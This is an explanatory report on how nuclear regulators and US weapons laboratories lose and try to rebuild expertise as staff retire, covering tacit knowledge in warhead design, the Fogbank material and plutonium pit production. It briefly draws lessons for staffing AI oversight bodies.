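# Workforce aging and knowledge retention in nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories, and what they teach AI oversight bodies

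## What nuclear custodians must know and how they lose it

Nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories look after machines that outlast the careers of the people who built them. A nuclear power plant typically has a design life of 30 to 60 years, and some owners now plan for 80. The time from first design to final dismantling can exceed a century, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* (2022). Throughout that time, somebody has to be able to tell whether the plant is still safe, and the same is true of a warhead that stays in service for decades.

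Many nuclear organizations noticed the problem in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when a large part of the first generation of professionals retired or left. In response, and following a 2002 resolution of its General Conference, the IAEA started a program on what it calls nuclear knowledge management, which means organized methods of identifying, keeping and passing on nuclear expertise. The bodies that need these methods differ a good deal, but each is a custodian, meaning a body whose job is to keep a dangerous technology safe over a long period.

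### The institutions and what each must judge

A civilian regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, decides whether a company may build and run a reactor, and then inspects what the company does. Its staff must be able to work out for themselves whether an applicant's safety argument holds, because otherwise the regulator has to take the company's word for it. A rule that the NRC finalized in October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from demonstration reactors of the Energy and Defense Departments. But according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the agency insists that nothing in the rule allows it to forgo its own independent review. The NRC therefore still needs staff who can judge the data that applicants reuse.

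The US weapons laboratories, by contrast, must judge whether an aging warhead remains safe and would still work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore designed the nuclear part of every American warhead, and Sandia does weapons engineering and integration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). Laboratory staff have had to make this judgment without explosive nuclear tests since the United States stopped them in 1992.

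Contractors run these laboratories and the plants that make the parts, and federal employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversee the contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the contractor workforce at about 70,000 in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). The federal staff peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and had fallen by 236 by the second quarter of fiscal 2026, leaving about one federal employee for every 40 contractor employees. The federal staff have to know enough to recognize when a contractor's plan is unsound, even though they don't design warheads themselves. GAO counts both nuclear engineers and contract specialists among the posts critical to the mission.

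Naval Reactors, a joint office of the NNSA and the Navy, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It must judge whether each reactor can run safely and reliably for a long service life with a crew living next to it.

The IAEA sets safety standards, and its inspectors check that states keep declared nuclear material out of weapons. It doesn't license reactors, but its staff must be able to assess the work of national experts. Its requirements, quoted on its page on *Regulatory Competence Management*, oblige a national regulator to have "appropriately qualified and competent staff" and a process for keeping them competent. Its safety guide *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018) adds recommendations on organizing a regulator to work effectively and independently.

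### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and that a reader who never met the author can use. Examples include a plant's operating procedures and its equipment drawings and specifications. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody can. People pass it on by working together. One of the IAEA's examples is the ability to recognize illogical information. For instance, an inspector might read a maintenance log in which every entry looks plausible and see that the entries can't all be true. She may be unable to give a rule for how she does it.

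The IAEA places a third type, implicit knowledge, between explicit and tacit knowledge. It covers what an expert could write down but hasn't, such as the symptoms that come before a particular malfunction. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) treats implicit and tacit knowledge together as whatever people carry in their heads. The distinction between them matters to a manager whose engineer is about to retire. A good interviewer might get the malfunction symptoms out of the engineer in an afternoon, but a junior colleague would probably have to work beside the inspector for some years to learn how she spots a false log.

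Time to competence is how long a qualified recruit needs before doing the job without close supervision. It varies a lot by post. In the Energy Department's office for cleaning up old nuclear sites, the federal staff who oversee facilities and direct projects need a year or more of training to qualify fully, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026). For nuclear specialists generally, the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) outlines a career in which a newcomer takes one to four years to become an independent worker and four to ten to become the expert whom colleagues consult. An organization can therefore fill every post with qualified people and still have hardly anyone who can handle unusual cases.

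Attrition is the share of staff who leave an organization in a year through retirement, resignation or transfer. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), an NNSA-funded paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites industry figures for American nuclear power plants. Security workers had the highest attrition of the job categories listed, at 15.6 percent in 2022.

### How a retirement wave forms

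A country that decides to build reactors or warheads hires thousands of people in a short period, most of them young. When the building stops, the organizations are full, few people leave, and there is little reason to recruit. The IAEA records that interest in nuclear education declined while the industry stagnated, so the supply of recruits shrank as the existing staff aged. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power also reduced enrollment, as Boyles and colleagues describe. Thirty or forty years after the hiring boom, the cohort reaches retirement age at about the same time.

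An invented example shows why this is worse than it looks. Suppose a regulator needs 100 reactor reviewers, and a new reviewer takes five years to become competent. The regulator hires 20 reviewers, all aged 30, each January from 1971 to 1975, then stops hiring until they retire. Everyone retires at 60, so 20 leave each January from 2001 to 2005. The regulator replaces each retiree the same day, so its headcount stays at 100.

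| Year | Veterans | Recruits in training | Recruits who have qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2001 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 2002 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 2003 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 2004 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 2005 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2006 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 2007 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 2008 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 2009 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In 2005 this regulator is fully staffed, but nobody on the staff can do the job alone. It doesn't regain its original capacity until 2010. The cumulative shortfall comes to 500 person-years, or 100 posts times five years of training. Training also suffers. By 2004 each remaining veteran has four learners, and the recruits of 2005 never work with a veteran, so any tacit knowledge the first generation had can reach them only second-hand.

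If the regulator hires five years earlier, recruits arrive each January from 1996 to 2000, and the first 20 qualify in January 2001, just as the first 20 veterans leave. The regulator keeps 100 competent reviewers throughout, but its payroll climbs to 200 people in 2000 before falling back to 100 in 2005. The extra salaries add up to 500 person-years, which equals the competence the regulator would be missing if it hired later. Early hiring must be hard to justify to a finance ministry, because in 1996 nothing is wrong yet. Even if the regulator gets the money, it will have hired another bunched cohort, which will retire together from 2026 to 2030.

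Steady hiring would avoid the bunching. With 30-year careers, a staff of 100 loses three or four people a year, an attrition rate of about 3.3 percent. If people leave only after they have qualified, the share of staff in training at any moment is about the attrition rate times the years it takes to become competent. With five years to competence, that is about 17 people. At 10 percent attrition it would be 50 (or around 40, if trainees are as likely to leave as veterans). An organization can bear either high attrition or a long time to competence, but with both it is made up largely of beginners.

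Boyles and colleagues wrote in 2009 that half of American nuclear workers would be eligible to retire within five years, and that preparing a replacement might in some cases take longer than the time left before large numbers began to leave. Eligible people often stay on, so this was not a forecast of departures. In a simulation that the IAEA reproduces, a team at Los Alamos started from 56,000 plant operating staff in 2006 and found that the United States would need 44,000 hires by 2030 just to replace retirees if nuclear power kept its share of the electricity market. A workforce with perfectly even ages and 30-year careers would replace about the same proportion in 24 years, so the total isn't the problem. The risk depends on whether the departures are bunched together and whether anyone in mid-career is ready to take over.

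On the second point, the evidence for the weapons side is not encouraging. McAllister cites a 2022 RAND study that found an "age bathtub" in many parts of the American nuclear enterprise, with many people near retirement, many beginners and few in between. About 18 percent of the roughly 62,000 people at the NNSA and its laboratories, plants and sites are eligible to retire, and more than half have spent less than five years at their location. Some of those newcomers will have brought experience from elsewhere, so the workforce is less inexperienced than the second figure suggests. Still, it looks more like the workforce shown in the table for 2004 than the one for 2000.

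### Four ways of losing expertise

Managers can anticipate retirements because they know their employees' ages. Retirements do harm when recruitment has lapsed. GAO attributes the NNSA's recent fall in federal staff, for example, to very limited hiring while employees were choosing to retire or resign. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2026) reports that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people in the two years to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements.

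Other employers also hire people away, and the age of a workforce does little to predict these losses. NRC officials told GAO that competition from industry had hurt their workforce more in recent years. According to McAllister, most of the nuclear plant workers who quit during the resignations of 2020 to 2022 had ten years of experience or less, so the plants lost many of the people who should have become their next experts. Transfers within a company can do similar harm. Boyles and colleagues describe the Daya Bay nuclear station in southern China, where the average age of the roughly 1,860 staff was 34 and retirement was not the main threat. One of the companies behind the station planned 20 more reactors by 2020 and a workforce of 12,000 to run them. Daya Bay had to train the newcomers for the first new site and give up many of its own experienced people to the expansion. Its managers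 expected experience to be diluted, mostly because of growth.

An organization can lose skills when the work stops, even if all its staff stay. The IAEA's example is the construction of large reactors. Some countries that once had first-rate skills in this work went years without building a reactor and lost many of the specialized skills, which have been slow and expensive to rebuild. A milder loss occurs at individual plants, because design, construction and operation each employ different people. The engineers who tested every system before start-up have usually moved on by the time an operator, decades later, needs to know what they saw.

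Changes in technology can also make knowledge useless, even when the expert who holds it never leaves. Nuclear plants have been through this with the move from analog to digital controls. The IAEA warns organizations assessing their risks that after such a change they may no longer need knowledge they once thought critical. But new reactor equipment goes into an old plant, and engineers must understand the original design to fit it. Technological change in the nuclear field has therefore tended to add to what people must know more than replace it. It can also cause the loss of explicit knowledge, because records outlive the machines and software that read them, and each migration to a new medium risks losing some of them.

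These losses need different remedies. A raise may keep a reviewer from joining a reactor company, but it doesn't give reactor builders the work they need to keep their skills. A careful interview with a retiring engineer is of little use if the plant is about to replace the system she knows. We therefore need to know which remedies address which losses, and how strong the evidence is that they work. The same question now matters for AI oversight bodies, the public or independent organizations that test, audit or regulate advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Their staff can earn far more at the companies they examine, and the systems they examine change within months, so a method that took ten years to produce results at a nuclear agency may not work for them.

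## Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

A custodian loses more when its experts retire if much of what they knew was tacit. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed the common assumption that very little knowledge of nuclear weapons is tacit, and that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in textbooks. MacKenzie reprinted the paper almost unchanged in his book *Knowing Machines* (1996).

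"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a warhead takes judgment that nobody has managed to write down in full. New designers acquire it by working for years beside experienced ones and by comparing their predictions with test results. On this argument, if a country stops designing warheads and trains no new designers, the judgment disappears with the last of them, even if every drawing and report survives. A break of about two generations might be enough. Anyone who then wanted to build warheads would have the documents but would need to relearn the skills by trial and error, which would be more like inventing the bomb again than copying it.

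MacKenzie and Spinardi illustrate a further difficulty with the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The archaeologists can make the tools, but nobody can be sure they use the same methods as Paleolithic people. Likewise, a laboratory that had lost its designers and trained new ones might be unable to tell whether it had recovered the old skill or acquired a different one.

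### What designers told the sociologists

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. They discussed only unclassified matters, asking how designers worked rather than what any particular weapon contained.

The designers relied on computer programs, which they call codes, that were between 100,000 and a million lines long. One interviewee thought the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in a test explosion was within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why, so it might be badly wrong in other circumstances.

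An experienced designer had a feel for which parts of a code to trust. One interviewee tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic." Interviewees said that a recruit with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They estimated that the United States had only fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s. The judgment was also partly collective, since younger designers took their results to senior ones for review and colleagues criticized every design extensively before it went into production.

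Production also needed judgment, because specifications never covered everything and plant workers learned to fill the gaps. Incomplete specifications were later a problem with Fogbank, a warhead material. When a component arrived with a nick or a scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

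All this testimony comes from people with an interest in being hard to replace, and some were fighting a ban on nuclear tests at the time. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem and answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, didn't claim the codes were enough. This makes the testimony more credible, though even a designer who favors a ban probably likes to think his experience counts. The interviewees had also worked mostly on highly refined warheads, which are sensitive to small changes. Simpler designs are less sensitive, and it is less clear that they require judgment.

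Interviews also cannot establish that knowledge is tacit in the strong sense. One designer's failure to write a textbook suggests that the job is hard, but a team with more time and better interviewers might succeed.

### Building the bomb for the first time, and again

The history of the first atomic bomb provides evidence that depends less on designers' accounts of themselves. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that fall, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

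The physicists had judged the physics fairly well but underestimated the engineering. When the first recruits arrived in April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber could give them the essential idea of the bomb in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner had even advised a friend not to join the laboratory, saying the design would be easy once the plutonium was available.

Some of the growth had other causes, such as a decision to purify plutonium on the site. A more serious weakness, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, is that the physicists may simply have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but historians had not been looking for the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. The staffing figures therefore show that nuclear physics on paper was not enough to build a bomb, and that some of the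 best physicists in the world didn't realize this, but not how much of the missing knowledge was tacit.

Later programs are a better test of how much tacit knowledge matters, because some of them started with design information from earlier ones. The Soviet team had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, and set out to copy it. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and his scientists repeated most of the American calculations and experiments.

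Britain had an even better start, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare the country a repeat of the wartime effort. A 1944 plan had provided for fewer than 400 staff at a British atomic research establishment covering both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team had also changed the design it meant to copy.

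| Country | Program began | First test | Help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Stolen description of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known on weapon design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on design |

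Every later program in the table took longer than the first, but the extra years don't measure how long it takes to recreate tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a much larger undertaking than design, and the countries differed in money and urgency. In Britain, other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

Some evidence also counts against the thesis. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country outside the United States that tested a nuclear weapon succeeded on its first test. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. If designers could learn only from other designers, we would expect more failures.

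The laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, avoids one of these complications because it could draw on existing American stocks of nuclear material. Its cleared staff could also consult the records of Los Alamos. Yet its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and it had no success until 1955. Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, presents this as an excellent example of how hard the work is even for capable people with equal access to classified information. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and people who try something new may fail however much they know, which weakens the episode as evidence. It shows that good records didn't keep novices from failing when they tried to innovate, but not whether they could have copied an existing weapon.

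According to the magazine Nautilus, Livermore later asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons work to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. They succeeded, which seems to be evidence against the need for tacit knowledge. However, they only had to produce a design, and most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programs came in turning a design into a working device.

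### How far anyone could uninvent the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense," and the qualifications weaken the claim considerably. First, everyone now knows that the bomb works. Before 1945 several governments doubted that it was worth the cost, and losing the skill to build it would not revive that doubt. The Soviet Union moved from a modest research effort to a crash program only after the United States had used the bomb, and the British test of 1952 encouraged France.

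A country can also get some of the skills needed for weapons design from people who design civilian reactors or work with conventional explosives. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives these sources more weight than MacKenzie and Spinardi did. She found that states almost always staffed their nuclear programs with their own citizens, many of whom had first trained in foreign laboratories. South Africa, for instance, sent five future laboratory heads to the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and most of the training its scientists received abroad was in peaceful technology. A country that gave up its warheads but kept its reactors would presumably keep some of this expertise.

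Finally, the known programs may have been more elaborate than necessary. Most governments wanted a first bomb that would lead to a larger and better arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that someone who already had the nuclear material and was content with a crude weapon would need much less skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a rearming country down and gives others a better chance of noticing. For uninvention to last, states would still have to control nuclear materials and come to see their interests differently. Dennis largely agrees. He argues that a program without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but probably doesn't stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower." His agreement adds less support than it might, because he relies largely on the same cases and cites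 MacKenzie and Spinardi for several of them.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats tacit knowledge as one of several things that sustain a weapons program, along with materials, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are needed. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country no longer makes or uses a technology but still has the people, equipment and organizations to start again. In strong decline, the people who knew how to do the work have gone and what remains no longer works together.

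After the United States stopped nuclear testing, the Clinton administration required the Energy Department to remain able to carry out a test within 24 to 36 months. The department held exercises and kept a list of retirees it could call on. But in 2016 John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed." His assessment is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted, but it is one expert's estimate and concerns organizing a test rather than designing a warhead.

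The American program as a whole didn't fall into strong decline, and Ritchie draws on 2012 work by Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke to explain why. They described stockpile stewardship as a form of repair. The government rebuilt facilities, gave the laboratories a new purpose, and changed how they produced knowledge, relying more on modeling and simulation. Judgment therefore doesn't necessarily fade once tests end, because an institution may see the loss coming and spend heavily to prevent it. But if the repair replaces one kind of knowledge with another, somebody still has to find out whether the replacement is as good.

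### Whether computers and records shrink the tacit part

The problem may be shrinking. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people turn skills into written procedures and build them into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains people to use it. Weapons designers have seen a similar change in calculation, which wartime Los Alamos did partly by hand.

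Iraq's nuclear weapons program provides a practical test of the objection. From the mid-1970s, Iraq collected the open literature, obtained relevant computer programs, and bought a great deal of advanced equipment from Western companies. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found that the program still had no final design. A shortage of skilled people had held it back. Iraq had suffered other setbacks, including an Israeli air raid that wrecked its reactor in 1981, so lack of skill can't explain the whole delay, but buying the equipment clearly wasn't enough.

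The three-year suspension of US testing that began in 1958 is more relevant to an experienced laboratory. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the codes more during those years, although there were no tests to check them against. Some senior staff left, and the younger ones were especially inclined to believe the results. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of aging on their weapons. The veterans were recalling these events decades later, and the codes of the 1950s were primitive. They also believed that scientists now understood that particular fault, but added that the weapons of the 1950s had been more forgiving than modern ones.

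This suggests why PCR is a poor guide to weapons design. A laboratory soon finds out whether a PCR machine has worked, so it can safely leave the skill to the machine. Weapons designers lost their equivalent check when nuclear testing stopped in 1992, and Gusterson (2005) describes them trying to train successors to maintain devices that no one can test. Better computers probably reduce the skill needed for routine calculation, but they do less to replace the judgment needed to recognize a wrong result. Without tests, it also becomes harder to know who has that judgment.

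Records have a similar limit. The documents from Fuchs let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches in parallel, which must have saved much effort, but the team still had to learn to do the work. The objection is therefore about half right. Interviews from more than thirty years ago can't show how far today's codes have changed the balance.

### An argument for testing and a hope for disarmament

The claim that judgment fades without testing was clearly useful to designers who opposed a test ban, because it implied that a ban would eventually leave the country with weapons that nobody could vouch for. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them feared there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify weapons without testing them. The participants even raised the possibility that, if testing was over, the United States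 should consider giving up its ability to design and certify warheads.

Mackenzie and Spinardi saw hope in the possible loss of these skills. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented to the extent that they depended on skills that die with their holders, and they urged governments to seize the chance. People have continued to disagree about whether to fear or welcome such a loss. In the 1990s, critics of the shrinking American weapons program warned of "structural disarmament," while Ritchie cites the episode as a sign that disarmament could be made to last. Dennis would use the idea of tacit knowledge to slow down countries that want the bomb, by interfering with how they acquire skills. He also points out that Michael Polanyi, the chemist who developed the concept,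 had used it to argue against state planning of science.

Weapons designers and advocates of disarmament agree that much of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons is tacit, but their agreement is weak evidence because both groups gain if this is true. Designers want a reason to test, and advocates of disarmament want the loss of that knowledge to be hard to reverse. People who wanted both a test ban and a reliable arsenal had the opposite incentive, since they needed computing and laboratory experiments to be enough.

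## Production skills lost and recovered: Fogbank and plutonium pits

Weapons designers say their work depends on tacit knowledge, but this is hard to check. Manufacturing provides better evidence, because a product either passes its tests or fails them. One well-documented case is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in several US warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. When the government needed more some twenty years later, Y-12 at first could not make any that was good enough.

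### Eight years to remake an old material

At the end of the 1980s, more than 115,000 people worked on American nuclear weapons at 14 facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the Cold War, the government cut the budget and closed some facilities. In the early 1990s it decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant, leaving only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities. Nobody was yet planning to refurbish the warheads that contained Fogbank, so the decision wasn't obviously careless.

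In 2000 NNSA began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the public version of a classified audit, reports that NNSA recognized from the start that Fogbank was among the program's highest risks. The material was difficult to make, the government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

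NNSA therefore planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practice in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult.

NNSA carried out little of this as intended. Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, but then NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It funded more work from 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but they did less of this work than planned.

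NNSA gave up on the substitute almost immediately, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong. It also had better reasons for preferring Fogbank. Computer models weren't yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy wanted the material that had worked in nuclear tests. Replacing an old material is harder to justify without new tests, so the skill of making the old one matters more.

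The new plant was scheduled to open in March 2005 but started about a year late. In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue," which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and plants, but they could not solve the problem in time to deliver the first refurbished warhead in September 2007, as planned. That warhead was ready in September 2008. While it waited, the Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads.

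GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went to fixing production, and $23 million went to a second attempt at a substitute. The remaining $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, on standby for a year. Part of that money maintained the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

### An impurity that nobody had noticed

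"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains the cause of the trouble. The quality of the Fogbank made in the 1980s depended on an impurity. The original makers didn't know this, so they never specified how much of the impurity there should be or checked that it was there. The new plant made a purer material, so its quality was worse. Once investigators understood what the impurity did, staff could control it.

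Nobody had ever known, even tacitly, what the impurity in Fogbank did, so this was not a straightforward case of lost tacit knowledge. The makers were like a baker who credits her flour for a flavor that comes from an old wooden bowl. Even if she writes down everything she believes about her bread, a successor who follows the recipe correctly in a kitchen with steel bowls will get a different loaf.

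Complete records of what the original makers believed would therefore not have been enough, and neither would interviews with them. A chemical analysis of the old process's inputs might have detected the impurity, but people seldom measure what they think is irrelevant. The old plant had kept the quality up without anyone understanding why, and that protection ended when the government dismantled the plant.

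According to the Los Alamos article, the original makers had seen similar failures. Even without knowing the cause, a veteran who remembered those failures might have shortened the search by telling the new team where to look.

### Whether NNSA had forgotten the recipe

NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. In an August 2009 reply, reproduced in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had needed to rebuild a production capability from nothing and had met "the sort of challenges that are to be expected" with any complex material. It conceded that the retirement or departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, but said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

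This contradicts GAO less than it seems to. NNSA didn't claim that it had kept good records or that the experienced staff were still there, and in December 2008 it had written to GAO that it generally agreed with the classified report.

NNSA has a point that the difficulties were ordinary, especially since the original makers had some of the same failures. But it is hard to accept that NNSA still knew how to make Fogbank in 2007, when it was producing unusable batches and needed an investigation to find out why. It would be more accurate to say that its recipe had always been incomplete, and that this began to matter when the plant changed.

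GAO's auditors examined plans and budgets, interviewed officials and toured plants, and they blamed the delay mainly on poor management of a known risk. They noted that the new plant started about a year late, which almost exactly matched the delay to the whole program. This match could be a coincidence, but the other dates support GAO. NNSA had estimated that staff would need two years to perfect the process. The plant started in about the spring of 2006, and NNSA later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about as long as NNSA had expected, even with the impurity problem.

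If the plant had opened on time, the first warhead might well have been ready on time, despite the missing staff and records. The missing knowledge still meant two years of practice that a plant that had never stopped would not have needed. NNSA had allowed for those two years in its schedule, but lost the time because the plant opened late.

Both accounts have been used in arguments about whether to build new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that some people cited Fogbank as a reason to design replacement warheads, arguing that refurbishing old ones would not work in the long run. The group, which favors eventual disarmament, concludes from the Los Alamos article that NNSA only had to put some emphasis on restarting production. That understates the difficulty, since the work took eight years and an emergency effort missed its deadline. But NNSA did recover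 the process, largely by trial and error, after a break of well over a decade. The uninvention thesis would lead us to expect this, since the break was shorter than two generations.

### The restart of pit production

A plutonium pit is the core of a warhead, where the nuclear explosion begins. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in today's American warheads. It had stopped making pits by 1989, which left the United States without a pit factory.

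Los Alamos took up pit production on a small scale. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) announced that the laboratory had produced war-reserve pits, meaning pits certified for the stockpile, about 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped production. In October 2024 NNSA completed the first certified pit for a newer warhead, the W87-1, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. These gaps depend partly on when the government wanted pits and how much it was willing to spend, so they don't measure how long people needed to relearn the work.

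Making pits in quantity has been slower. The target is 80 pits a year by 2030, with 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *Don't Pull the Trigger*, a Common Dreams opinion article opposing the plan, traces the target to a congressional requirement and the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy. NNSA has not dropped the figure. Defense Daily's *NNSA No. 2 Committed To A "Two-Site Solution" For Pits* also gives a requirement of at least 80 a year, with Savannah River making more than 50 once its plant is finished.

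How close Los Alamos has come to the target is unclear. Its director, Thom Mason, said that the laboratory had exceeded all its objectives for pits, but he didn't say what they were and said he couldn't give the exact number of pits. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee considering the fiscal 2027 budget that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. Defense Daily's report of his remarks, *Energy Secretary*, gives a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration in its headline. If Los Alamos made all 100 in the three years from 2026 to 2028, it would average about 33 a year, enough to meet its own share of the target but less than half of the total.

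The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the program, points to a longer delay. NNSA once expected Los Alamos to complete its preparations and start making 30 pits a year by 2026, at a total cost of $3 billion. The group cites a more recent NNSA budget request that extends the preparations to at least the end of fiscal 2032. Some production can happen before then, and some already has. But for the country to reach 80 pits a year by 2030, Los Alamos would have to reach its full rate before completing its preparations, and Savannah River would have to finish building a new plant and start production there.

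### Missing skills and missing buildings

Los Alamos has produced certified pits for the stockpile in two separate periods, so a complete loss of skill can't explain why the country is so far from making 80 a year. Space and equipment seem to matter more. The Los Alamos Study Group quotes a 2019 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the government, whose analysts judged it "very high risk" to seek more pits from the laboratory's existing plutonium building by adding equipment and a second shift. But a second shift also needs trained people, and a laboratory team that can make a few good pits may not be able to staff a factory.

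NNSA is building a training center at Savannah River, without nuclear material, so that workers can learn pit production before the factory is ready. Officials marked the delivery of the center's first operations equipment in September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*. Training workers early should help avoid one of the mistakes at the Fogbank plant, where the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff on the new equipment. It is too early to know whether practicing without plutonium will help workers become competent sooner.

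Some of the delay that appears to come from the lack of a building was also due to a shortage of people who had recently built one, and some was due to how NNSA had divided responsibility. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought that a lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines had made problems more likely. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA then demanded stricter ones at a late stage, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The manager of the warhead program could not settle the dispute because he had no authority over the construction.

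NNSA has not fully corrected these faults. It improved its cost estimates and made the managers of its plutonium program report every quarter to the W87-1 program. But GAO later noted that NNSA had not carried out the 2009 recommendations to set realistic schedules and to coordinate new buildings with the warhead programs that need them. GAO found continuing problems with facilities for pits, uranium, lithium, high explosives and several other materials. Problems across so many materials suggest that NNSA's planning and construction practices cause much of the delay, since lost knowledge is unlikely to explain every case.

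A stock of old parts can make up for both kinds of loss for a while. To refurbish the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a material it no longer made. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better one and failed. Then the military relaxed a requirement, which made the original material acceptable, and NNSA salvaged enough of it from retired bombs. This worked partly because the government had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

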